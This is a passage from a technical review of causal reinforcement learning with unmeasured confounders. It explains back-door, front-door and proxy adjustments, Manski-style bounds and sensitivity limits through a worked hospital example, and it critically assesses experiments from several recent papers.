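This equation assumes that the environment draws w afresh at every step, from a distribution that depends only on the current state. Wang and colleagues point out that averaging over w then leaves an ordinary MDP. If w instead persists across steps, as a patient's frailty does, the problem is a POMDP.

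An invented hospital example shows how large the error can be. Half of the patients are fit (W = 1) and half are frail (W = 0). Doctors prescribe a drug (A = 1) to 80% of fit patients and 20% of frail ones. Of the patients with a prescription, 90% take the drug (M = 1), and 10% of those without one get hold of it anyway. The probability of recovery is

P(R = 1 | M, W) = 0.2 + 0.3M + 0.4W.

The hospital's records omit W. Since 80% of the patients with a prescription are fit, and 20% of those without, the records show recovery rates of

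P(R = 1 | A = 1) = 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.79

P(R = 1 | A = 0) = 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.31.

If the hospital prescribed the drug to everyone, or to no one, half of the patients concerned would be fit:

P(R = 1 | do(A = 1)) = 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.67

P(R = 1 | do(A = 0)) = 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.43.

The recorded difference is 0.48, twice the true difference of 0.24. Suppose the side effects of a prescription are as bad as losing 0.3 of a recovery. A planner that uses the recorded rates prescribes, because 0.79 − 0.3 = 0.49 is more than 0.31. Under the true rates, it is better not to prescribe, because 0.67 − 0.3 = 0.37 is less than 0.43.

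Such errors compound over several steps. Suppose 0.79 and 0.67 were estimates of the chance that a treated patient stays well for one more day, with W redrawn daily. The probabilities of five good days in a row would be about 0.31 and 0.14, so an overestimate of 18% for one day would grow to more than 100% for five.

### Back-door adjustment

Suppose the records did contain W. Among patients with a prescription, 87% of the fit and 47% of the frail recover, and giving each group its share of the whole population yields 1/2 × 0.87 + 1/2 × 0.47 = 0.67. This is back-door adjustment. In general, for a set of recorded variables u,

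P(s′ | s, do(a)) = Σ P(u | s) P(s′ | s, a, u),

with the sum over u, and the same averaging works for rewards.

The graph determines which variables can serve as u. A back-door path is a route through the graph from the action to the outcome that starts with an arrow into the action, such as A ← W → R. It creates a correlation that is not an effect of the action. Pearl's back-door criterion requires that u contain no effects of the action and that u and s together block every back-door path. Conditioning on a variable blocks a path if the variable is a link in a chain or a common cause. If the variable is a common effect of two others on the path, the path is already blocked, and conditioning on the variable opens it. Once u and s block every back-door path, any correlation between action and outcome within a group of cases with the same s and u comes from the action. The formula then averages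 over these groups with weights P(u | s), which do not depend on the action taken.

The lemma in the previous section required the learner to condition on every direct cause of the action. The back-door criterion can be met without conditioning on all of them. Suppose doctors prescribe according to an impression they never record. The impression reflects the patient's frailty, and frailty affects recovery only through blood pressure, which nurses record. The only back-door path is then A ← impression ← frailty → blood pressure → R, and adjusting for blood pressure blocks it, even though the file contains neither the impression nor the frailty. The learner needs the graph to know that blood pressure is sufficient, because the recorded data alone don't show it.

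A learner cannot average over a confounder it lacks, but back-door adjustment may need only some other variable on the path, as in the blood-pressure case. A learner can also have a variable during training and lack it when acting. Wang and colleagues study this arrangement, in which the offline records contain u but the agent does not see u when it acts. (They call w a confounder even where the records contain part of it.) A hospital's research files, for example, may include laboratory results that a bedside device will never receive. Similarly, if the league published players' medical reports from past seasons, the hockey coach could compute the effect of an order to shoot without knowing anyone's health during a match. An agent that had u while acting would do better to treat u as part of the state when choosing actions, which would make the adjustment unnecessary.

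If the training records contain no variable that blocks the path, the objection holds and the learner has to find another method.

### Front-door adjustment

In the hospital example, the records omit W but could include M, whether the patient took the drug. They would then show these recovery rates:

| | Took the drug (M = 1) | Did not (M = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription (A = 1) | 0.82 | 0.52 |
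| No prescription (A = 0) | 0.58 | 0.28 |

The front-door method splits the effect of the prescription into two stages, from A to M and from M to R. Fitness influences drug-taking only through the prescription, so nothing confounds the first stage and the recorded 90% and 10% are already causal.

The second stage is confounded, because patients who took the drug are more likely to have had a prescription and so more likely to be fit. However, the only back-door path from M to R is M ← A ← W → R, and A blocks it. The learner can therefore apply back-door adjustment with the prescription in the role of u. Half of all patients have one, so

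P(R = 1 | do(M = 1)) = 1/2 × 0.82 + 1/2 × 0.58 = 0.70

P(R = 1 | do(M = 0)) = 1/2 × 0.52 + 1/2 × 0.28 = 0.40.

Joining the stages gives

P(R = 1 | do(A = 1)) = 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.67,

and for do(A = 0) the result is 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.43. Both are correct, and W appears nowhere in the calculation. It works because 80% of patients with a prescription are fit and 20% of those without, so averaging the two rows in equal parts recreates a population in which half are fit.

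With a state s included, the formula is

P(s′ | s, do(a)) = Σ P(m | s, a) Σ P(a′ | s) P(s′ | s, a′, m),

where the outer sum is over m and the inner sum runs over all actions a′, whichever action a is under evaluation. (Simply averaging the table's columns, as if M were a back-door variable, also happens to give 0.67 and 0.43 here. That is an accident of the numbers. If the 0.4 in the recovery rule were 0.2, the true values would be 0.57 and 0.33. The front-door formula would return them, and the column average would give 0.51 and 0.39.)

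The graph must meet three conditions, all given s. Every directed path from the action to the outcome must pass through m, no open back-door path may connect the action to m, and the action must block all back-door paths from m to the outcome. In the hospital, this means that a prescription helps only through the drug and not, say, through the comfort of being treated. Among patients with a prescription, fit ones must also be no more likely to take the drug than frail ones, and a doctor might well doubt that. The data must also contain all four kinds of patient in the table, including those who took the drug without a prescription.

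### Proxies for the hidden variable

Sometimes the records contain no suitable variable on the paths but do contain imperfect measurements of the confounder. Suppose every patient fills in a questionnaire Z before admission to the hospital and does a short exercise test O on arrival. A fit patient gets a good result on the questionnaire with probability 0.9 and on the exercise test with probability 0.75. For a frail patient, these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.25. Neither result influences the treatment, the recovery or the other result.

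Using the exercise test in place of W in back-door adjustment removes only a small part of the error, because among patients with the same test result, those with a prescription are still more likely to be fit. For do(A = 1), this adjustment gives about 0.77, compared with the raw 0.79 and the correct value of 0.67.

Using both measurements removes the error. Take the patients with a prescription and split them by questionnaire. In the group with good questionnaires, 83% recovered and 70% had a good exercise test. In the other group, 63% recovered and 45% had a good test. For patients with the same treatment, the recovery rate and the share of good tests both rise in a straight line with the share of fit patients, so they also lie on a straight line when plotted against each other. Its slope is (0.83 − 0.63) / (0.70 − 0.45) = 0.8. In the hospital as a whole, half of the tests are good. The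 recovery rate on the line at that point is

0.63 + 0.8 × (0.50 − 0.45) = 0.67.

The learner has found the effect of prescribing to everyone without knowing how accurate either measurement is.

For hidden variables with more values, matrices take the place of the line. With a column for each value of Z,

P(r | do(a)) = P(r | Z, a) P(O | Z, a)⁻¹ P(O).

The inverse exists only if the proxies are informative enough. If the questionnaire were unrelated to fitness, the two groups would give the same point, and one point does not determine a line. If the proxies are weak, the two points are close together, and small sampling errors change the line's slope a lot. The graph must also show that Z is related to the outcome and to O only through the hidden variable and the action, and that the action does not influence O.

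Another way to write the same calculation is with a bridge function, which assigns a number to each value of O so that the average of these numbers within each questionnaire group equals that group's recovery rate. For patients with a prescription, the numbers are 1.07 for a good test and 0.27 for a bad one. Their average over the whole hospital is 0.67, though the numbers themselves are not probabilities, since one is greater than 1. Bridge functions also work for continuous variables, where there is no finite matrix to invert.

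Experiments with proxies do not always test the correction. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey that includes experiments, compares a "causal" policy with a standard one on three simulated one-step problems: choosing a drug dose, a price and an advertising bid. A hidden number U between 0 and 1 determines the best action, the behaviour policy acts on a biased estimate of U, and the data include Z, an unbiased proxy for U with little noise. The causal policy earned an average reward of 0.712, 65% more than the standard policy's 0.432.

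But the causal policy receives Z as an input when it acts, and the standard policy does not. Z shows the causal policy almost exactly what the best action depends on, so that policy should do better whether or not anybody has corrected for confounding. A fairer comparison would give both policies Z, or use Z in training and withhold it from both when they act. The survey also describes the method as back-door adjustment, which is only approximately right for a noisy proxy, though the approximation is good here because the noise is small (a standard deviation of 0.1). The same experiments tested how well each method predicts the value of a policy from the data. The causal method's average error was about 0.20, compared with 0.39 for the standard method, but its predictions correlated only weakly with the true values (about 0.17).

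### Combining adjusted records with exploration

Wang and colleagues use adjusted records to shorten an agent's own exploration. Their algorithm, deconfounded optimistic value iteration (DOVI), assumes that transition probabilities and expected rewards are linear in d known features φ(s, a, u). Averaging these features over u gives adjusted features ψ(s, a). Because averaging preserves linearity, the effect of an action is linear in ψ with the same unknown coefficients. DOVI can therefore fit one set of coefficients ω to both the offline records and the agent's own experience. For offline transitions, it fits φ(s, a, u) · ω to the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. For the agent's own transitions, where u is missing, it uses ψ(s, a) · ω instead.

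The algorithm is optimistic, meaning it adds a bonus to the estimated value of any action whose effect is still uncertain, which makes the agent try that action. The bonus depends on how much one more trial would reduce the uncertainty about ω. Informative records have already reduced that uncertainty, so the agent spends less time on actions that the records cover well.

Regret is the total reward lost while learning, compared with following the best policy from the start. For K episodes of H steps each, T = HK steps in all, Wang and colleagues prove that with high probability the regret is at most a constant times

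Δ × √(d³H³T),

up to a logarithmic factor. The factor Δ measures how much the agent's own experience adds to what the adjusted records already contain. Without useful records it is itself only logarithmic, and the regret grows with √T, which is the best possible rate for online learning. With good records it shrinks towards zero. In a simple case that the paper uses for illustration, with data spread evenly over the d features and n offline episodes, Δ is approximately √log(1 + K/(n + d)). For d = 10 and K = 10,000, this is about 2.6 without any records and about 0.3 with 100,000 recorded episodes. These figures describe an upper bound on regret, and the actual saving could be larger or smaller.

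DOVI+ is the front-door version, for records that omit the confounder altogether but include an intermediate variable m. It treats m as an extra half-step between the action and the next state, which doubles the episode length to 2H. Its regret bound contains the sum of two factors like Δ, one for each kind of half-step.

Both algorithms require knowing either the adjusted features or the distribution that produces them. This is a moderate requirement for DOVI, because the records contain u and the learner could estimate P(u | s) from them. It is harder to accept for DOVI+, where some features are averages over a variable that nobody has observed.

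Wang and colleagues call DOVI model-free, which is accurate in the usual sense because it fits action values directly, without building a transition table for planning. They also show that its regression amounts to estimating P(s′ | s, do(a)) and converges to it. A causal graph can therefore correct for confounding without model-based planning, so the benefit of an explicit model must be something other than this correction.

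### Learning a corrected model

Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, set out to build a model that standard planners can use when the confounder is a hidden context, such as a patient's risk profile. The model has two parts. The transition part, which they call a surrogate, is

P(x′ | x, a) = Σ P(x′ | x, z, a) P(z | x, a),

where x is the recorded state, z is the context and the sum is over z. The reward part corrects for confounding with proxies. Earlier and current observations of the patient play the roles of the questionnaire and the exercise test, and the calculation contains one inverse matrix for each time step. An extra observation from before the first decision starts the chain.

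The weights in the surrogate, P(z | x, a), come from the behaviour policy. The surrogate is therefore the same model that a learner would get by counting observed transitions, with the same bias. If recovery were the next state in the hospital example instead of the reward, the surrogate would still predict 0.79 for a prescription whose true effect is 0.67. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos describe the future-value term of the Bellman equation as identifiable from the observed transitions. The observed frequencies are identifiable, but they generally differ from those under a new policy. The surrogate is safe to use if the context affects only rewards, or if the behaviour policy did not respond to the context.

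The reward correction needs certain matrices to be invertible. One of them relates the previous observation to the current full state, which consists of the recorded state and the context. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos note that the condition fails if the context is redrawn independently at every step, because past observations then carry no information about the current context. Their method is therefore meant for contexts that persist over time, whereas the context in the confounded MDP of Wang and colleagues depends only on the current state.

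A more basic difficulty appears in the paper's numerical example, a simulated intensive care unit where a patient is in one of four states of severity and has a hidden risk profile, low or high, that never changes. This makes eight full states but only four possible observations, so the matrix has eight rows and four columns and lacks an inverse of the kind the proof uses. The same mismatch arises whenever the recorded state is the only observation and the context has at least two values. The theorem could apply only with richer proxies, such as additional measurements of the patient.

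The simulation's results are therefore hard to interpret. In the simulation, doctors choose among three intensities of treatment over nine hours and respond to the hidden risk. Over 1,000 simulated episodes, the policy learned with the corrected model earned about 1.4% more than the policy learned with simple averages, but the paper gives no margin of error. The models differed more clearly in prediction. The naive model fitted single steps well but drifted from the true distribution of patient states over the following hours, while the corrected model had a consistently smaller error from the second step onwards. Correcting rewards cannot by itself improve predictions of states. The method fits transitions, action values and a policy jointly, so the reward correction may have influenced the transition estimates, but no result in the paper guarantees that it moves them towards the interventional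 ones.

An earlier method, from *Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Confounded POMDPs* (Hong, Qi and Xu, 2024), corrects the transitions as well. It applies to environments where a hidden state influenced the behaviour policy, the rewards and the later states. For each time step, it uses one bridge function for rewards and another for transitions between observations. The current observation has the role of the exercise test, and the earlier history, together with a measurement from before the first decision, has the role of the questionnaire. Hong and colleagues prove that chaining the bridge functions over time gives the correct distribution of rewards under any policy based on the observed history. The proof assumes that suitable bridge functions exist and that the history is informative enough about the hidden state.

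The method estimates the bridge functions in two stages, using part of the data for each. To plan cautiously, it collects all the bridge functions that fit the data nearly as well as the best ones, computes each policy's value under the least favourable of them, and chooses the policy with the highest such value. The data then need to cover only the situations that the best policy leads to. Hong and colleagues prove a bound on how far the chosen policy falls short of the best one. Even under the most favourable smoothness conditions, this bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of second-stage records, so halving it takes at least sixteen times as many records. They left practical tests to future work.

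The explicit model has two advantages over model-free methods that also use proxies. *Pessimism in the Face of Confounders* (2022) identifies the value of a policy with bridge functions, and *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) does so for actions that can take any value in a range, such as doses. Those bridge functions represent the value of one policy, so comparing a thousand policies requires solving for them a thousand times. The bridge functions in the model describe the environment, so one set works for every policy. Hong and colleagues point out that their error bound therefore does not grow with the number of candidate policies, whereas the bound in the 2022 work does. Their model also gives the whole distribution of rewards, which matters to anyone who wants to avoid bad outcomes as well as raise the average. However, it has to represent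 complete distributions of rewards and observations, and evaluating a policy means integrating over many steps. They expect that the model-free approach may be easier when there are few candidate policies and the state space is very large.

A later paper, *Cross-fitted Proximal Learning for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2026), adopts the bridge functions of Hong and colleagues for transitions too, and states that observed transitions are generally biased relative to what a planner needs. Its contribution is to use the data more efficiently. It divides the records into several parts rather than splitting them once, uses each part in turn for the second stage and the rest for the first, and combines the results. The method was tested on a simulated two-step problem in which a hidden yes-or-no factor influenced both the action and the next state. With 1,920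 records, the mean squared error in the predicted average next state fell from 0.0771 with a single split to 0.0248 with the new method. With only 240 records, the new method had an error of 0.0797, about the same as the single split with eight times as many. The experiment measures how well the method recovers an average, and does not show whether a planner would choose better actions.

Longer problems are much harder if the policy uses the whole history. *Breaking the Order Barrier*, on evaluating policies in confounded POMDPs with finitely many observations and actions, gives an error bound proportional to

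(T/√n) × (number of observations × number of actions)^(T/2)

for such policies, where T is now the number of steps in an episode and n is the number of recorded episodes. With four observations and three actions, as in the simulated intensive care unit, keeping the exponential part of this bound in check takes twelve times as many records for every additional step. Under suitable conditions on the proxies, the same work obtains bounds without the exponential factor for policies that look only at the current observation.

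## Bounding the effect of an action when the graph cannot determine it

Every method in the previous section needed a suitable extra variable in the records. Suppose the hospital's records contain only prescriptions and recoveries. Many structural causal models then share the correct graph and reproduce the records exactly but imply different effects of a prescription, so the effect is not identifiable. Still, the effect lies within a certain interval in all the models that fit the data. Working out that interval is called partial identification, and its simplest form comes from the economist Charles Manski.

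### The interval for a single action

Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and divide all occasions in state s into two groups. On a fraction P(a | s) of them, the behaviour policy chose action a. An order to take a would have changed nothing there, so the average reward is the recorded one, E[r | s, a]. On the other occasions the policy chose something else, and the records contain no information about what a would have brought. Call that unknown average x. Then

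E[r | s, do(a)] = P(a | s) E[r | s, a] + (1 − P(a | s)) x.

Since x can be anything from 0 to 1,

P(a | s) E[r | s, a] ≤ E[r | s, do(a)] ≤ P(a | s) E[r | s, a] + 1 − P(a | s).

The width of the interval is 1 − P(a | s), so it depends only on how often the behaviour policy took action a in state s. Collecting more data from the same policy does not narrow the interval.

In the hospital, half of the patients get a prescription, and the recorded recovery rates are 0.79 with a prescription and 0.31 without one. The bounds on the recovery rate are [0.395, 0.895] if everyone is prescribed the drug and [0.155, 0.655] if no one is. The true rates, 0.67 and 0.43, lie within these bounds. But the two intervals overlap, so we can't tell from the records alone whether the drug helps or harms.

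Half of the hockey players who are close to the goal shoot, and half of those shots go in. If the coach ordered all of them to shoot, the probability of scoring would therefore be between 1/4 and 3/4. It would be 1/4 if the players who pass are injured and could never have scored, and 3/4 if they would all have scored. The match records would be the same in both cases. In the example, the true value is 1/4. If the coach is willing to assume that the players who passed would have scored no more often than those who shot, the interval narrows to [1/4, 1/2].

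Without further assumptions, the intervals for any two actions always overlap or at least touch, as they do in the hospital, so confounded records alone can never prove that one action is better than another. This is because the lower bound for an action a never exceeds the upper bound for another action b. The lower bound for a is at most P(a | s), and the upper bound for b is at least 1 − P(b | s), which is at least P(a | s) since the two probabilities add up to no more than 1.

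A cautious planner can still choose the action with the highest lower bound. In the hospital example it prescribes the drug, which is correct if there are no side effects. If side effects reduce the value of prescribing by 0.3, its lower bound falls to 0.095, below the 0.155 for not prescribing, and the planner correctly stops prescribing. It gets both cases right partly by coincidence, because without side effects the lower bounds of the two actions differ by 0.24, the same as their true values.

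When rewards are at least 0, the reward this choice guarantees cannot exceed the average that the behaviour policy already earned. That average is the sum of P(a | s) E[r | s, a] over all actions, and each lower bound is one term of the sum. Here the guaranteed recovery rate is 0.395, while the hospital's doctors achieve 0.55.

### Bounds in a Bellman equation

The same reasoning applies to transitions. Under do(a), the next state is s′ with probability at least P(a | s) P(s′ | s, a), and the remaining probability, 1 − P(a | s), could go to any state. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put both bounds into a Bellman equation for the best achievable value:

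Q_low(s, a) = P(a | s) [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_low(s′)] + (1 − P(a | s)) [r_min + γ min V_low(s′)].

V_low(s) is the largest Q_low(s, a) over all actions, R(s, a) is the average recorded reward, and r_min is the lowest possible reward. The first bracket is the ordinary Bellman calculation from the records. The second covers the cases where the behaviour policy chose a different action, and it combines the worst reward with the worst next state. Li and colleagues prove that applying the equation repeatedly converges to a lower bound on the true optimal value, provided that the hidden variable is drawn independently at every step and every action occurs in every state.

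How fast the bounds widen depends on the problem. If each day brings a separate reward between 0.395 and 0.895, the widths add up, and the total over five days is between 1.975 and 4.475. The bounds are much worse if one bad day ends everything. In the earlier example of five good days in a row, the same daily bounds put the chance between about 0.01 and 0.57, while the true figure is 0.14. The upper bound is a little over twice the lower one after one day and about sixty times the lower one after five.

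The equation also has a close connection to imitation. Call the first bracket G(s, a) and the second B. Then

Q_low(s, a) = B + P(a | s) × (G(s, a) − B).

If the actions have similar recorded consequences G, Q_low is highest for the action that the behaviour policy chose most often. A learner that follows Q_low chooses a less common action only if that action's recorded consequences are good enough to make up for its rarity.

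### Pessimism offline and optimism online

Lower bounds suit an offline learner, which cannot correct its mistakes by trying actions. An agent that can explore can use upper bounds. Replacing r_min with the highest possible reward and the worst next state with the best turns the equation above into an upper bound on the optimal value.

Suppose a program takes over prescribing in the hospital and can see the outcomes of its decisions. If it explores optimistically, it tries the action with the highest upper bound on the recovery rate. The upper bounds from the records are 0.895 for prescribing and 0.655 for withholding, so it starts by prescribing. After enough patients, it learns that the recovery rate with the drug is close to 0.67. This exceeds 0.655, so withholding the drug cannot be better, and the program does not need to test it. Without the records, which could not rank the actions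 by themselves, it would have had to test both.

Bareinboim and colleagues call this combination causal offline-to-online learning, and they describe versions for one-step problems and for dynamic treatment regimes. A dynamic treatment regime is a rule for choosing a series of treatments, each of which may depend on the patient's responses so far. Earlier, Zhang and Bareinboim derived bounds for such regimes from confounded records and used them to narrow the set of models that an optimistic agent considers as it explores. The regret then depends on how informative the bounds are. If doctors almost never gave a certain treatment, its upper bound stays close to 1 and the agent has to test it anyway.

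### Limiting how strong the hidden variable can be

The intervals above allow for a confounder of any strength. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (Bruns-Smith, 2022) limits that strength with a number Γ, an approach taken from statistics. Knowing the hidden variable may multiply or divide the odds of an action by at most Γ. The hospital's doctors prescribe to half of all patients, odds of 1 to 1. The odds are 4 to 1 for fit patients and 1 to 4 for frail ones, so the true value of Γ is 4.

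A limit on Γ restricts how far the recorded outcomes can be from representative. To correct for the confounder, each recorded case with action a would need the weight P(a | s) / P(a | s, u), where u is the hidden value. The learner does not know these weights, but with p = P(a | s) they must lie between

p + (1 − p)/Γ and Γ + p(1 − Γ).

For Γ = 4 and p = 1/2, the range is 0.625 to 2.5. The weights must also average to 1 so that the corrected probabilities still sum to 1. The lower bound is the smallest average reward that any permitted set of weights can produce, and a small linear program finds it for each state and action. For Γ = 2, dropping the averaging condition lowers the bound for prescribing from 0.685 to 0.593, and Bruns-Smith warns that this looser version becomes too conservative to use as the number of steps grows.

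Applied to the hospital, the method gives these intervals for the recovery rate:

| Limit Γ | Prescribing to everyone | Prescribing to no one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no confounding) | 0.790 | 0.310 |
| 2 | 0.685 to 0.843 | 0.233 to 0.465 |
| 3 | 0.580 to 0.860 | 0.207 to 0.540 |
| 4 | 0.494 to 0.869 | 0.194 to 0.569 |
| No limit | 0.395 to 0.895 | 0.155 to 0.655 |

The two intervals do not overlap as long as Γ is below about 3.3, and in this range the analysis ranks the two options correctly, though at Γ = 2 the first interval does not contain the true value of 0.67. Γ cannot be estimated from the records, so it has to be chosen from knowledge of how doctors decide. Analysts usually raise Γ until the conclusion no longer holds, then ask whether a hidden influence that strong is plausible. If side effects carry a penalty of 0.3, the naive advice to prescribe is already in doubt at a Γ of about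 1.7, and a hospital that knows its doctors pay attention to frailty should not trust that advice.

Γ limits only the link between the hidden variable and the action. With an explicit transition model, one can also limit the hidden variable's link to the outcome. Bruns-Smith does this with a robust MDP, in which the transition probabilities are known only to lie within some set and the planner evaluates each policy under the worst member. Experts can shrink the set. Suppose they are confident that the recovery rate on the drug for patients without a prescription would be at most 0.4 below the rate for those who received it. Then x is at least 0.39, and the lower bound for prescribing rises from 0.395 to 0.59, even with no limit on Γ. Bruns-Smith finds that the model-based approach gives sharper lower bounds than the model-free one because it can use limits of this kind.

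All of this assumes that the hidden variable is drawn afresh at each step. Bruns-Smith considers the assumption reasonable for shocks to oil supply in successive quarters, but not for most of medicine, where unrecorded factors such as a patient's socio-economic status hardly change between visits. If the hidden variable persists, the recorded state and action are no longer enough to predict the next state. Many standard evaluation methods are then biased even if the data come from a randomised trial.

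This explains a disagreement in earlier work. Kallus and Zhou, in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020), obtained informative bounds over an unlimited number of steps by assuming that the unobserved confounder is drawn afresh at each step. Namkoong and colleagues, also in 2020, allowed the confounder to persist across steps and obtained informative bounds only when confounding was confined to a single step. Bruns-Smith finds even these bounds too wide for practical use.

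A hidden variable that never changes can also be inferred from a long enough history. If each patient permanently belongs to one of a few hidden types, for example, the record of treatments and responses eventually shows which one. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (Kausik et al., 2022) uses this idea for what it calls global confounders. It clusters the recorded histories, gives each cluster its own MDP, and proves how much data the method needs. In a simulator of sepsis treatment, the method did significantly better than methods that ignore the confounder. The bounds are widest in the intermediate case, where the hidden variable lasts long enough to break the Markov assumption but the histories are too short or too similar to reveal it.

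### Pessimistic learning in masked Atari games

Li and colleagues implemented their lower-bound equation in Causal-DQN, a modified version of the deep Q-network (DQN), which is a model-free method that trains a neural network to output a Q-value for each action. At every recorded step, the action that the demonstrator took gets the usual training target. Every other action gets a pessimistic target, r_min plus the discounted value of the worst state in a random sample. Averaged over many steps, these targets reproduce the equation without requiring an estimate of P(a | s) or a transition model.

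The experiments used twelve Atari games with parts of the screen hidden from the learner. This created confounding because the demonstrator, a previously trained agent with memory, saw the whole screen. In Pong, the mask covers the opponent's paddle and the score. The demonstrator tends to hit the ball to the centre when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so to a learner who cannot see the opponent, shots to the centre look better than they are. Causal-DQN learned to aim at the corners and won 21 to 0, the maximum score.

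On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, Causal-DQN averaged 1.04 after a million steps. Two ordinary DQNs, one with memory and one without, saw the same masked screen and also learned from the demonstrator's play, but averaged 0.09 and 0.10. A third DQN saw the masked screen but learned from its own exploration instead of demonstrations, and averaged 0.13.

The comparison is fair in the information it gives the first two baselines, but it does not isolate the effect of confounding. An ordinary DQN that learns from someone else's play often overestimates actions that are rare in the data, even without a confounder. In six of the twelve games, the mask covered only the score and the number of remaining lives, which Li and colleagues say should not be a major factor in play. The ordinary DQNs failed in those games too. In Breakout, one of the six, the DQN without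 memory scored 1.2 and Causal-DQN scored 131.2. The tables include neither a conservative offline method, which would address the overestimation of rare actions, nor an imitation learner. The missing imitation learner matters more, because the lower bound closely follows the demonstrator's most common actions.

Causal-DQN beat the demonstrator in seven games. Simple copying would probably not do that often, although choosing the demonstrator's most common action can filter out occasional mistakes. The theory does not guarantee beating the demonstrator, because the lower bound never exceeds the demonstrator's own value. The theory also does not quite fit the games, because the proof requires independent noise at every step and an opponent's paddle stays close to where it was a moment ago.

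With a second, stronger demonstrator, Causal-DQN averaged 0.55 of that demonstrator's level, though its absolute scores rose in most games. In Boxing it learned nothing, because the new demonstrator fought in the hidden half of the ring, and bounds cannot make up for situations the learner never observes. When the researchers hid the other half instead, Causal-DQN reached the maximum score of 100.

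### Optimistic bounds as a guide for simulated robots

*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) uses the upper bound in reward shaping to speed up an agent that learns by its own exploration. Reward shaping gives an agent extra rewards as hints. In the potential-based form, each state has a potential φ(s), and the agent receives γφ(s′) − φ(s) on top of the normal reward. These additions cancel out over a whole episode except for a term that no policy can influence, so a bad potential can slow learning but cannot change which policy is best. Shaping can therefore tolerate bounds that are loose or slightly wrong.

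Their potential is the upper bound on a state's value. They compute it from two to four million recorded steps per task, by training one model of the recorded actions and another of how the state changes. The agent that then learns online is model-free and uses soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions such as motor forces.

Confounding again comes from hidden information. The policies that produced the data had all the sensor readings, but the researchers deleted one to four of them from the data and from the agent's observations. They did this in 18 variants of six simulated tasks. One variant of Hopper, a one-legged robot, lacks the angle of the thigh joint. In that variant, plain SAC reached a return of 1,450 and the shaped version reached 2,762, compared with about 3,500 with all sensors.

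Across all variants, with plain SAC set to 1, the results were as follows:

| Method | Used the offline data? | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SAC shaped with conservative Q-values | Yes | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| SAC shaped with a reward learned from demonstrations | Yes | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| SAC with memory | No | 1.93 | 0.89 |
| SAC shaped with the causal upper bound | Yes | 1.29 | 1.09 |

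The causal bound did better than the two other shaping methods, which are the fair comparison because they had the same data and the same missing sensors. About half of the mean gain over plain SAC comes from one variant, Hopper without four of its angular velocities. Without that variant, the mean would be about 1.14. Results varied widely between runs in many tasks.

SAC with memory had the highest mean, even though it had no offline data. It failed on the more complex robots but did far better than the causal method in several variants. In the Hopper variant with four missing velocities, it reached 3,468, compared with 1,442 for the causal method. An agent can estimate a missing velocity from successive positions, so this "confounder" can be partly recovered from history. The missing velocity is also not the fresh noise that the theorem assumes.

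The practical algorithm also departs from the theorem by replacing action probabilities with Gaussian densities, looking for the best nearby state instead of the best state overall, and averaging over recorded actions where the equation takes a maximum. The learned potential may therefore not be an upper bound. The experiments also set γ to 1 in the shaping term while the agent discounts by 0.99, so the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged holds only approximately. Juliani and colleagues chose the shaping strength for each task by final performance and name automatic tuning as an open problem.

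### Pessimism about a shortage of data

Pessimistic planning is also used when the effect of an action is identifiable but the number of records is limited. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, choose the policy with the best worst case in this setting, where the uncertainty shrinks as the number of records grows.

Their identification relies on an instrument, a recorded variable that influences the action, is unrelated to the confounder and affects the outcome only through the action. If the hospital sometimes ran short of the drug for reasons unrelated to its patients, the shortages could serve as an instrument. They also use two datasets, because neither matches the environment where the policy will operate. The first has the same reward and transition mechanisms as that environment but a different distribution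 of a side variable W, which the action does not influence. The second matches only in its distribution of W. The method learns from the first dataset how rewards and next states depend on the state, the action and W, then averages over W as it occurs in the second to produce an explicit model of rewards and transitions.

In a simulation with four states, four actions and five steps, a hidden variable influenced the recorded actions, the rewards and the transitions. The learned policy fell short of the best policy by 0.119 with 1,000 recorded episodes per dataset, and by 0.005 with 32,000. The comparison methods were versions of the same program with a part removed. The shortfall stopped improving at about 0.055 without the instrument, levelled off between 0.02 and 0.04 with only the first dataset, and stayed near 0.44 with simple averages over the pooled data. The errors of these versions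 grew with episode length, while the full method's error stayed flat.

The version without the instrument adjustment and the version with simple pooled averages both had the two datasets, so their errors come from ignoring the confounder and, for the pooled averages, also from mixing mismatched data. In this experiment the program planned with its best estimate of the model, so the results test the identification rather than the worst-case planning. Liao and colleagues built the simulation so that the instrument is valid, which nobody can fully check in real records. If the instrument were invalid, the confidence set would still shrink with more data, but around the wrong model. Manski's wide intervals do not have this weakness, because they require no assumption about where the confounding comes from.

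## Counterfactual reward and transition models

The bounds on a confounded action depended on one unknown number, the average reward x that action a would have brought when the behaviour policy chose a different action. This reward is counterfactual because a was not taken on those occasions. A structural causal model defines such quantities exactly and, if its functions are known, determines their values.

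### Three queries about the same action

Interventional, what-if and hindsight queries can all concern the reward of an action a in a state s. They differ in the occasions they cover:

- The interventional query P(r | s, do(a)) covers every occasion in state s.
- The what-if query P(rₐ | s, b) covers only the occasions on which the behaviour policy chose action b.
- The hindsight query P(rₐ | s, b, r′) covers only the occasions on which it chose b and reward r′ followed.

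As before, rₐ is the reward that action a would have produced. The same definitions give counterfactual transition models if we replace rewards with next states.

An interventional probability is an average of what-if probabilities, weighted by how often the behaviour policy chose each action:

P(r | s, do(a)) = Σ P(b | s) P(rₐ | s, b),

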